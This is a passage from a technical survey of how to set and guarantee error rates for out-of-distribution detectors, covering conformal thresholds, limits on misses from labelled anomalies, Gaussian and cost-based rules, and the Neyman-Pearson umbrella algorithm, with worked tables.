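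| Margin, for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.2 | Anomalies needed | Inputs if 20% are OOD | Inputs if 2.5% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven formula, 1,000 candidate thresholds | 17,450 | 87,000 | 698,000 |
| Proven formula, one candidate threshold | 9,000 | 45,000 | 360,000 |
| Tuned constants, as measured | 354 | 1,770 | 14,167 |
| Hultberg and colleagues | 84 | 420 | 3,360 |

The formula of Hultberg and colleagues suggests that the original proof is loose and makes the task look more demanding than it is. They study prediction sets, but their theorem also covers a threshold on OOD scores if the anomalies are independent and experts label all of them, as is the case during start-up.

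They need fewer anomalies partly because they avoid the division among candidates. Raising the threshold can only reduce misses, so if the system picks any threshold that is too low, its estimated miss rate must also be too low at the highest unsafe candidate. The margin therefore needs to hold only at that candidate. The same argument should work for the weighted estimate, which also falls as the threshold rises, and would cut the original requirement from 17,450 anomalies to about 9,000.

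Most of the remaining saving comes from the variance. The original formula allows for each anomaly shifting the total by a full unit, but an event that happens 5% of the time has a variance of only 0.05 × 0.95, or about one-twentieth of that.

With 354 anomalies, the tuned margin is 4.8 percentage points and the proven margin of Hultberg and colleagues is 3.5. With 20,000 anomalies, the margins are 0.70 and 0.57 points. The tuned margin is therefore wide enough for independent, fully labelled anomalies, although its designers had no proof of this.

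This proof doesn't cover the labels collected after start-up, which are dependent and weighted. A developer could meet the proof's conditions by spot-checking a random sample of all inputs, flagged or not, and setting the threshold only from anomalies found in those checks. The threshold would then improve more slowly, because the system would ignore most labels on flagged inputs.

Some real oversight schemes are similar but fix the number of reviews in advance. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% a month. If 2.5% of patients had a condition that the system wasn't built for, the first 500 would include only 12 or 13 of them, far too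 few to show that the system misses at most 5% of such patients, even with the smallest margin in the table.

### The cost of labels

The start-up work is done once, but experts must keep labelling for as long as the detector runs. In the Gaussian example with 20% OOD, a detector at the target threshold of 0.58 flags about 277 of every 1,000 inputs, and spot checks at p = 0.2 add another 145. Experts therefore label about 42% of all inputs. Under the rule that accepts 95% of normal inputs, they would label about 22%.

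With the extra labels, the system misses about 8 anomalies per 1,000 inputs instead of 22, counting the two or so that spot checks catch. That is about 15 extra labels for each extra anomaly caught. If only 2.5% of inputs are OOD, it rises to about 135. Labelling 15 more scans may be reasonable to find one more patient with an unrecognised disease, but labelling 135 would be hard for most hospitals to manage.

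Fewer spot checks would considerably reduce the labelling effort. Yamada and colleagues varied p on similar Gaussian data, again with 100,000 inputs and 20% OOD. Their method also updates the score, but the score in this experiment was a linear function of a single number, so it had little room to improve.

| Spot-check probability p | Labels per 100,000 inputs | Normal inputs accepted at the end |
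|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36,235 | 86.8% |
| 0.10 | 39,257 | 87.4% |
| 0.20 | 46,229 | 87.4% |
| 0.40 | 59,535 | 87.5% |

The average miss rate stayed below 5% in every row. Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.05 required about 10,000 fewer labels and reduced the share of normal inputs accepted by less than one percentage point. The usual setting of 0.2 therefore seems to use more labels than necessary when the anomalies are stable, though its more frequent checks would reveal a change sooner.

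Spot checks can also focus on the most informative inputs. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let the labelling probability q vary from input to input and weight each label by 1/q. Under certain conditions, the best q is proportional to the outcome's uncertainty, measured by its standard deviation. An accepted input with a 50% chance of being anomalous would then get a label about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. In simulations and on ImageNet, with a labelling budget of 30% of inputs, this approach came closer to the ideal threshold than random labelling did with the same budget, and its guarantee held at all times.

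Xu and colleagues limit errors as a share of all inputs. Applied to OOD detection, a 1% limit would mean that at most 1% of all inputs are anomalies that the detector accepts. If 20% of inputs are OOD, this allows a miss rate of up to 5%. If only 1% are OOD, the detector could accept every anomaly and still meet the limit. A user who wants to limit the miss rate would also need to know how common anomalies are.

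Ye and colleagues use much less labelling but offer no error guarantee. Physicians review at most 5% of images, chosen from those that score just above an estimated boundary between normal and OOD. The system then adjusts the scores of later images that resemble the reviewed ones. The average FPR95 on four medical benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. If FPR95 has its usual meaning for scores of this kind, the detector still missed about 60% of anomalies when it accepted 95% of normal images.

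The improvement was also uneven. FPR95 fell from 51% to 22% on one set of tissue images, but only from 76% to 74% on a set of skin conditions. Since physicians never review images that score far above the boundary, we can't tell from their labels how many of those images are anomalies. Random spot checks improve a detector less efficiently, but they let us measure how many anomalies it misses.

### When experts are wrong

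All these calculations treat the expert's labels as correct, and the experiments used the datasets' own labels. Yamada and colleagues consider assuming correct labels reasonable for specialists in safety-critical fields and leave noisy labels to future work. But even a small error rate can matter, and its effect depends on which mistakes the experts make.

Suppose 2.5% of inputs are OOD and experts wrongly call 2% of normal inputs anomalous. A fully labelled set of 1,000 inputs would then contain 25 real anomalies and about 20 false ones, so normal inputs would make up 44% of the examples that set the threshold. To accept at most 5% of those examples, the detector would have to flag nearly nine in ten normal inputs, assuming the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the score. The limit on misses would probably still hold, but the detector would save very little work.

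The opposite mistake, underestimating the miss rate, is more dangerous. An anomaly that gets a high score may also look normal to a doctor. If doctors recognised every anomaly the detector flagged but only half of those it accepted, a true miss rate of 9.5% would appear as 5%. More labels would not correct this, because the margin covers only sampling error.

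## The view that a model of the data or the costs should set the threshold

Any method that works by counting examples needs a lot of data to achieve small error rates. A conformal wrapper needs at least 999 normal calibration inputs before it can flag anything at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and limiting misses takes hundreds or thousands of labelled anomalies. Supporters of a third view need less data because they make assumptions about how the data behave.

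Supporters of this view argue partly that ranks discard information. A new score just below all the calibration scores gets the same p-value as a much stranger one far below them. With 20 calibration inputs, both get 1/21, or 4.8%. If the developer knows that normal scores are Gaussian, the same 20 inputs are enough to set a rule that flags any score more than 3.98 sample standard deviations from the sample mean and has a false-alarm rate of exactly one in 1,000. (The figure would be 3.29 if the developer knew the true mean and standard deviation.) A model also lets the developer weigh the costs of the two errors against each other, instead of limiting one and leaving the other uncontrolled.

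### A threshold from a formula

The simplest guarantee of this kind applies to Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that a network's features z for normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes the correlations between features and puts them on the same scale, so D² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian variables and follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The developer looks up the value that a variable with this distribution exceeds with probability α and flags every input whose D² is larger. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the cut-off is 10.8 with one feature, 13.8 with two and 29.6 with ten. This method needs no calibration set, only enough normal data to estimate μ and Σ well.

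Most classifiers have several classes, and the usual score uses the distance to the nearest class mean. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) describes the exact distribution of that distance as very complicated, because the distance is the smallest of several dependent variables. The formula is therefore exact only for a single class. With more classes, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α, because the nearest mean is never farther away than the mean of the input's own class. This guarantee assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance.

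### Heavy tails

A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the Gaussian assumption. With one feature, the one-in-1,000 rule flags inputs more than 3.29 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the feature actually follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are more common. A cut-off at u standard deviations then gives a false-alarm rate of

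(2/π) × [arctan(1/u) − u/(1 + u²)].

At u = 3.29 the rate is 1.07%, or about one in ninety.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Cut-off in standard deviations | Actual rate under the t distribution | Calibration inputs a conformal wrapper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 4.3% | 19 |
| 1% | 2.58 | 2.1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 1.07% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 3.89 | 0.67% | 9,999 |

At 5% the formula gives slightly fewer false alarms than intended, so a developer who tested it at that level would find nothing wrong. At 0.01% it gives 67 times as many as intended. The formula is therefore least reliable at the very small levels where it would save the most data. A conformal wrapper keeps to the intended rate under either distribution, but only if the developer has the calibration inputs listed in the last column.

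Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026), in *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, found the same pattern in simulated particle physics data. They look for unusual particle showers in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures particle energy, and treat showers from single photons as normal. Their model is a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between data and Gaussian noise. It turns each shower into 504 numbers, which should be independent and standard Gaussian if the shower came from a photon. They sum the squares of these numbers in each of 14 detector regions, so each sum should follow a chi-squared distribution, and they score a shower by its most extreme region.

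For photons, the averages and spreads of the 14 sums were close to the theory, but 1.5 to 5.6 times as many photons as expected, depending on the region, lay beyond the one-in-1,000 point. A chi-squared threshold that allowed for the 14 regions flagged six times the intended share of photons. A conformal threshold, with about 6,000 calibration photons in each of five energy ranges, flagged an average of 0.9 in 1,000.

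Features from image classifiers often have heavy tails too. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the features of several ImageNet models with a Gaussian fit. SwinV2 and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the spread of their features varied between classes. A vision transformer trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation fit the Gaussian model closely and also detected anomalies better. When each detector accepted 95% of normal images, Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of the images in NINCO, an OOD test set, with this transformer's features and 58.2% with SwinV2's.

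Müller and Hein found that rescaling every feature vector to length one brought the features closer to Gaussian and consistently reduced misses across 44 models. Even so, they set the threshold by ranking normal data, not by the chi-squared formula. That seems sensible, since a Gaussian model that is too inaccurate to set the threshold can still provide a useful score.

### Modelling only the tail

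A compromise is to fit a curve to the calibration scores and use it to extrapolate beyond the most extreme score. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for prediction intervals, using a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the far tails of many common distributions, including the Student t. The same step would work for an OOD threshold, and would let a developer estimate a one-in-10,000 threshold from perhaps 1,000 scores. The estimate assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the most extreme calibration score, which the developer can't confirm from the scores alone.

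Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) study the kind of smooth curve that the nonconform package offers, a sum of small bumps placed over the calibration scores, in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*. The curve has no finite-sample guarantee, but they prove that its false-alarm rate approaches the intended one as the calibration set grows. Beyond the most extreme calibration score, the p-value depends almost entirely on the shape and width of the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, it falls as fast as a Gaussian tail, so heavy-tailed scores would again cause too many false alarms when the intended rate is very small.

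### A goodness-of-fit test in the space of a flow

Flows also allow a more general test. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, train a flow on normal images and run it backwards to turn a new image into noise. If the flow were perfect, the noise values from a normal image would be independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image gives 3,072 values, enough for a statistical test on a single image.

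The method calculates two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the numbers and measures how far their distribution departs from a standard Gaussian, with extra weight on the tails.
- The spectrum statistic looks for patterns across the image. It breaks the noise into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. The result should be about 1 for pure noise, and it rises when neighbouring numbers depend on each other.

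Each statistic becomes a quantile, the share of normal calibration images whose value is no higher. The OOD score is the larger of the two quantiles, and a higher score means a more unusual image. A threshold of 0.95 would flag more than 5% of normal images, because an image is flagged if either quantile exceeds 0.95.

Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration images in two. They use the first half to calculate the quantiles and the second half to learn how the combined score behaves on normal images, and they flag a new image if its score falls in the top α fraction of the second half's scores. This last step controls the false-alarm rate. It is close to an ordinary conformal threshold, and it does not rely on the Gaussian theory or assume that the two statistics are independent. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level.

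For the same reason, false alarms stay at the intended rate even when the flow is imperfect. The flow in these experiments failed to turn large plain backgrounds into Gaussian noise, even in normal images, so many normal images had a high Anderson–Darling statistic. The calibration images pass through the same flow and also include plain backgrounds, so their scores are high too, which raises the threshold. The flow's errors therefore cause extra misses instead of extra false alarms.

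The theorem behind the method is much looser than its results. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits the false-alarm rate to

α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n),

where n is the total number of calibration images. With the 5,000 images set aside from CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the extra terms add 14.6 percentage points, so a 5% level comes with a limit of nearly 20%. Most of this seems unnecessary. Once the first half has fixed the quantiles, the combined score is just another fixed score, and a conformal p-value from the second half needs only the last term, about 2.7 points.

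No such bound exists for misses without an assumption about the anomalies. Bomatter and colleagues analyse one case, in which the noise from anomalies is Gaussian but has the wrong spread. The miss rate then depends mainly on the Anderson–Darling statistic, because a change of scale doesn't affect the spectrum statistic. Real anomalies vary much more than this. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the method reached an AUROC of 94.6% on house numbers but only 67.1% on celebrity faces.

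### Modelling or inventing the anomalies

*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, GROOD, that models anomalies explicitly. GROOD takes features from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, and calculates two scores for each class: the output of a linear classifier and the similarity to the class average. It then fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to the scores of normal images and assumes a very broad Gaussian, centred on zero, for anomalies.

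GROOD flags an image when the ratio of the normal density to the anomaly density is too low. The user chooses a false-alarm rate, which Vojíř and colleagues call a false negative rate, and the two Gaussians determine the bound on the ratio that gives that rate. If anomalies were equally likely everywhere, the rule would reduce to the chi-squared formula with two features. That formula also flags images that match a class unusually well. Centring the anomalies on zero makes the rule flag mainly images with low scores.

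GROOD's false-alarm rate depends only on the Gaussian for normal images. A wrong guess about the anomalies therefore changes which images GROOD flags but not that rate. An error in the Gaussian does change the rate, and in some tasks Vojíř and colleagues had 100 or fewer examples to fit it. They report excellent detection on several benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and 95% of normal images accepted, GROOD missed none of the house numbers and 13% of images from CIFAR-100. Neither this measure nor AUROC tests whether the formula gives the false-alarm rate the user chose. To get that rate, a developer could treat GROOD's ratio as a score and calibrate its threshold on normal data.

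Other researchers train the network on artificial outliers. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) generate outlier feature vectors by moving away from a class average in directions where normal features hardly vary. They stop where the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out normal images. The resulting outliers are unusual but not trivially easy to recognise, and the network learns to separate them from normal features.

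The two percentiles resemble significance levels of 5% and 1%, but they come with no guarantee. The network keeps changing, and the held-out images influence its training, so those images are no longer exchangeable with new ones. Karzanov and Detyniecki obtain a guarantee with another set of normal images that they use only after training. They calculate a conformal p-value for each class and flag an image if the largest p-value is below the chosen level.

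This last step often removed most of the detector's power. With the energy score, their network reached an AUROC of 99.6% on photographs of unfamiliar dog breeds. With conformal p-values, two of its three versions fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They suggest that small calibration sets caused the drop, and the arithmetic supports this. The ten dog classes had about 139 training images each. If a tenth went to calibration, as the figures for their largest dataset imply, each class had about 14, so no p-value could be below 1/15, or 6.7%, and the detector could not flag anything at a 5% level.

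The third version, however, had an AUROC of 2.4%, which means that the detector ranked nearly all the unfamiliar dogs as more normal than the familiar ones. Small calibration sets can't explain this, because they make p-values coarse, which pushes AUROC towards 50%. A score with its direction reversed is a more likely cause.

### Letting costs decide

The methods so far limit an error rate that someone has to choose. Decision theory can derive the threshold from the consequences of errors instead. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of input x under the normal and OOD distributions. Flagging x is a mistake if x is normal, so its expected cost is proportional to C_F(1 − π)p_in(x). Accepting x is a mistake if x is OOD, so its expected cost is proportional to C_M π p_out(x).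 The cheaper choice is to flag x when

p_out(x) / p_in(x) > C_F(1 − π) / (C_M π).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is a bound that depends only on the costs and the base rate. The running Gaussian example shows how far the threshold can move. Its normal scores are centered around 5.5 and its OOD scores around −6, both with a standard deviation of 4.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Bound on the ratio | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
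|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | −2.18 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 13% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 1 | 39 | −5.35 | 0.3% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 3.9 | −2.14 | 2.8% | 17% |

A fixed error limit also implies a view about costs. The usual rule of accepting 95% of normal inputs puts the threshold at −1.08. This threshold minimizes the expected cost if 20% of inputs are OOD and a miss costs 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. If only 2.5% are OOD, it does so only if a miss costs about 21 times as much.

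The rule's weakness is how much the developer has to know. Suppose a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, and the developer assumes that 20% of inputs are OOD when only 2.5% are. The rule would then produce about 128 false alarms and one miss per 1,000 inputs, instead of 27 false alarms and four misses. The total cost would be about twice what it would be with the correct OOD rate.

The OOD density is even harder to know. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that if anomalies are spread uniformly over the input space, the rule simplifies to flagging inputs where the density of normal data is low. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) combines this assumption with Gaussian classes to argue that distance to the nearest class mean is the optimal score. The argument is exact for a single class but only approximate for several, because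 the density of normal data is then a sum over all the classes, not just the nearest. Uniformity also depends on the developer's choice of features, because anomalies that are uniform in one set of features are generally not uniform after a nonlinear transformation.

### Plugging in off-the-shelf scores

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned the cost rule into a practical method. They consider a classifier that should decline to answer on anomalies and also on normal inputs that it would probably get wrong. The user sets a cost c_in for rejecting a normal input and a cost c_out for accepting an anomaly, and a wrong answer on an accepted normal input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. Here the costs already include the base rate. The best rule rejects x when

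(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − probability of the likeliest class) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

If c_in and c_out add up to 1, wrong answers cost nothing extra and the rule becomes the OOD rule above.

The plug-in method replaces the unknown class probability with the maximum softmax probability, and the unknown ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) with any OOD score. Users who would rather limit the total share of rejected inputs can adjust one parameter until the detector meets that limit.

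Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the method's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most four times the sum of two average errors, one in the class probabilities and one in a rescaled version of the density ratio. The method accepts any score, but this guarantee is useful only for an accurate one. If both errors averaged 0.05, the bound would allow an excess of 0.4 on a total cost that can't exceed 1. Developers usually can't measure the second error because they don't know the OOD density. The bound also doesn't limit false alarms or misses separately.

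Unlike a conformal threshold, the method uses the sizes of the OOD scores as well as their order, so doubling every score can change the decisions.

In experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, the plug-in rule's performance depended heavily on the OOD score it used. They took ImageNet as normal data, tested on eight OOD datasets, and measured the average cost of errors across different rejection rates. The rule had the lowest cost on five of the eight datasets when it used a score based on how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of variation. With a score based on the total size of the features, it did worse than maximum softmax probability alone on all eight.

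They also tried learning the density ratio from a mixture of normal and OOD images, like those a deployed system might collect. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and house numbers as the test anomalies, the cost was 0.221 when the mixture contained house numbers, and 0.289 or 0.315 when it contained other kinds of images. The simpler version, which used no OOD data, had a cost of 0.205 with its better score.

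### Score-specific and score-agnostic guarantees compared

The methods in the first two rows and the last row of the table have score-specific guarantees, which depend on a particular model or on an accurate score. Conformal wrappers and thresholds set from labelled anomalies have score-agnostic guarantees. Fitted tails fall in between because they work with any score but rely on a model of the most extreme values.

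| Method | Main assumption | Error it limits | Data it needs | Smallest usable level | Effect of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared formula | Gaussian features with a shared covariance | False alarms | Enough normal inputs to estimate the mean and covariance | Any | Many times too many false alarms at small levels |
| GROOD | Gaussian scores within each class | False alarms | Normal inputs from each class, sometimes 100 or fewer | Any | False-alarm rate off target if the normal model is wrong; more misses if the anomaly model is wrong |
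| Fitted tail | The fitted curve holds beyond the calibration scores | False alarms, approximately | A moderate number of normal inputs | Any, with growing uncertainty | False-alarm rate off target at small levels |
| Conformal wrapper, including a calibrated flow test | Exchangeable normal inputs | False alarms | At least 1/α − 1 normal inputs | 1/(n + 1) for n calibration inputs | More misses; false alarms stay within the limit |
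| Threshold from labelled anomalies | Independent inputs from a fixed mixture, with correct labels | Misses | Hundreds to thousands of labelled anomalies | No fixed minimum, but halving α takes about four times the data | More false alarms; misses stay within the limit |
| Plug-in cost rule | Accurate class probabilities, density ratio, costs and base rate | Neither rate; limits the excess expected cost | Existing scores on the right scale | Not applicable | Higher cost than necessary, by an amount that is hard to measure |

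## Whether the guarantee holds on average or for the detector in hand

A conformal threshold at a 5% level limits the false-alarm rate to 5% on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. But the developer draws only one set, and the detector applies the resulting threshold to every input. If that set gives a threshold with a 7% false-alarm rate, the rate will stay at 7% however long the detector runs, and a million normal inputs will produce about 70,000 false alarms instead of 50,000.

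Researchers disagree about whether an average guarantee is good enough. Bates and colleagues accept that it may satisfy someone who runs many independent applications, but argue that a company with one set of clean data learns little from it about its own system. They instead offer a calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds for the calibration set in hand except with a small probability δ. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) traces such guarantees to work by Vovk in 2012 and Duchi in 2025. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the error rate is within the limit α with probability 1 − δ.

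### How far one detector can stray

If the n calibration scores are independent and no two are equal, the share of normal inputs that score below each one is uniform between 0 and 1, whichever out-of-distribution score is used. When the threshold is the r-th lowest calibration score, the detector's true false-alarm rate is therefore the r-th lowest of n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. The conformal rule uses r = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, which is (n + 1)α rounded down.

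The mean of this distribution is m = r/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). For a 5% level, the law gives these figures:

| Calibration inputs n | Rank r | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Range for the middle 90% of detectors | Detectors with a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2.0% to 9.0% | 44% |
| 999 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% |
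| 9,999 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% |

With 99 calibration inputs, one developer in 20 gets a detector with a false-alarm rate above 9%, and developers can't tell from the calibration data whether theirs is one of these. More data narrow the range of rates but don't reduce the share of detectors above 5%, because the conformal rule sets the average rate at exactly 5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

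Smaller levels need more calibration data. Bates and colleagues note that the spread relative to the level shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so a 1% level needs five times as many calibration inputs as a 5% level for the same relative precision. Even with 1,600 calibration inputs, about 3% of detectors set for a 1% false-alarm rate would have a true rate above 1.5%.

A developer can also use the law to plan data collection. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), a paper on predicting which states a system can reach, inverts the Beta distribution to find the calibration set size needed for a chosen confidence. For a conformal threshold at a 5% level, about 1,400 inputs are enough to keep the true rate at or below 6% with 95% probability.

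Novello and colleagues checked the law on real images. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set they computed a threshold at a 10% level and measured its false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so photographs. The histogram of the 53 rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With only 53 sets, the experiment tests the centre and spread of the distribution much better than its tails.

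The experiment also came close to meeting the Beta law's main condition, that the data be independent, because all the photographs came from one large collection. The average guarantee needs only exchangeable data. If a hospital calibrates on ten nearly identical scans from each of 100 patients, its 1,000 scans carry little more information than 100, and the false-alarm rate will vary much more than the law predicts for n = 1,000.

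Randomising the p-values doesn't remove the luck of the draw. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, studied p-values that use random numbers to fill the gaps between ranks. Their normal scores followed a standard Gaussian, the anomalies lay 1.5 standard deviations away on average, and they tested 200,000 inputs of each kind against one fixed calibration set. The results at a 5% level were:

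| Calibration inputs | Method | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary p-values | 3.5% | 37.1% |
| 50 | Randomised p-values | 4.6% | 41.9% |
| 500 | Ordinary p-values | 5.7% | 46.5% |
| 500 | Randomised p-values | 5.7% | 46.5% |

With 50 calibration inputs, the conformal rule rounds 2.55 down to a rank of 2, and randomising recovers most of the power lost to this rounding. With 500, there is little rounding to undo, and the false-alarm rate of 5.7% comes from the chance makeup of the calibration set. The detector calibrated on that set raised too many false alarms, but it also caught more anomalies than a test based on the true distribution of normal scores, which caught 44.1%. An unusually low false-alarm rate reduces power without the developer noticing.

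### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

A developer who wants the limit to hold for one particular detector has to lower the threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, worked out by how much. Neyman and Pearson's theory of hypothesis tests limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. The "umbrella" covers any classifier that produces a score. For normal inputs, with high scores meaning normal, the algorithm runs as follows:

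1. Train the score on part of the data and keep n normal inputs for calibration.
2. Score the calibration inputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank r, calculate the probability that a threshold at the r-th lowest score has a true false-alarm rate above α.
4. Use the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, and flag every input that scores below the r-th lowest score.

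The probability in step 3 comes from counting. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of normal inputs fall below. The false-alarm rate exceeds α only if the threshold lies above q, which happens when fewer than r calibration scores fall below q. Each calibration score does so with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a Binomial(n, α) distribution. Step 4 therefore looks for the largest r such that

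P(Binomial(n, α) < r) ≤ δ.

With ties, the true probability can only be lower, so the guarantee still holds.

With too few calibration inputs, no threshold meets the condition. The lowest possible threshold is the lowest calibration score, at r = 1. It fails if none of the n scores falls below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). For α = δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 calibration inputs, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. For α = 0.01 and the same δ, the minimum is 299, compared with 99 for the average guarantee.

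The minimum number of inputs is 45 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and 29 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Tong and colleagues swap these two figures, so a developer who relied on their text could collect too few inputs for a 5% limit.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = δ = 0.05, the algorithm gives r = 39, while the conformal rule gives r = 50. The table below shows how much the smaller r raises the miss rate in the Gaussian example, where a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 11% of anomalies. The last column gives the miss rate for a detector whose false-alarm rate equals the average in the previous column.

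| Calibration inputs | Conformal r | Umbrella r | Average false-alarm rate with the umbrella | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 99 | 5 | 2 | 2.0% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 39 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 464 | 4.6% | 12% |

The stronger guarantee roughly doubles the misses with 59 inputs, but adds about one miss per 100 anomalies with 10,000. Raising the confidence also has a fairly small effect once the set is large. With 1,000 inputs, reducing δ from 5% to 1% lowers r only from 39 to 35.

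### How often ordinary thresholds break the limit

Tong and colleagues showed why the correction is needed by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 observations divided about equally between two Gaussian classes whose means were two standard deviations apart. For each dataset, they chose the threshold that flagged as many inputs as possible while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the sample from the protected class, which corresponds to normal inputs here. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. With the umbrella algorithm and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the thresholds did.

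Five-fold cross-validation, which estimates error by dividing the data into five parts, did no better than the simple rule in this simulation. Cross-validation corrects for a model that fits its training data too closely, but the score here needed no training. Averaging the error over five equal parts therefore gives the same answer as measuring it on the whole sample.

The conformal correction wouldn't have helped much either, because adding 1 in the conformal p-value corrects the average false-alarm rate but not its spread across calibration sets. By the Beta law, with 500 normal inputs the simple rule exceeds a 5% limit about 55% of the time and the conformal rule about 47%.

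Half of the thresholds break the limit, but most of those exceed it only slightly. A threshold with a true rate of 5.1% counts as a failure just as one with 9% does. By the same law, 95% of the simple thresholds would have a true rate below about 6.9%. Whether this excess is acceptable depends on whether 5% is a rough target or a firm limit.

### Too few examples of the class to protect

The umbrella algorithm can also limit misses if the developer has labelled anomalies. To do so, it sorts their scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold just above the r-th highest. Tong and colleagues had such uses in mind, since the error they want to limit is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy.

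With α = δ = 0.05, 59 labelled anomalies are enough for the umbrella algorithm to set a threshold just above the highest anomaly score. At δ = 0.2, 32 are enough, while the adaptive method with the smallest proven margin needs at least 84. The umbrella algorithm needs fewer because its guarantee covers only a threshold that the developer sets once, from a number of anomalies fixed in advance.

Even 59 examples can be hard to find. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset in which only 31 of 181 patients have mesothelioma. A doctor who wanted to miss at most 5% of mesothelioma cases, with 95% confidence, would need almost twice that many, and some of the 31 would be needed to train the score. Tong, Xia and colleagues propose a threshold with no minimum sample size, but it assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance,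 so if the data have heavy tails, the miss rate could exceed the chosen limit.

### Software for the umbrella method

Feng, Li and Tong (2020) maintain *nproc*, the original package for the programming language R. Its current version dates from January 2020. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer R package for classes ranked by importance, such as severe, mild and healthy. It sets a separate limit for each class on how often the classifier assigns cases from that class to a less important one.

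*Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Ordered Classes* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) is the manual for version 0.2.1 of the package. The package works with two or more classes and accepts scores from a model the user has already trained. To limit false alarms, a user would list normal inputs as the most important class.

Both packages take labelled examples of more than one class as input. A developer who has only normal data and a finished score needs neither package, because r is the δ-quantile of the Binomial(n, α) distribution, which most statistical software can compute with one command. If r is zero, the calibration set is too small.

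### A limit at every threshold at once

The umbrella guarantee applies to one threshold, for a level the user chose in advance. A hospital might prefer to try several thresholds and keep the one that sends a manageable number of scans to its doctors. Each threshold has its own chance of breaking its limit, so the chance that at least one does is higher than δ.

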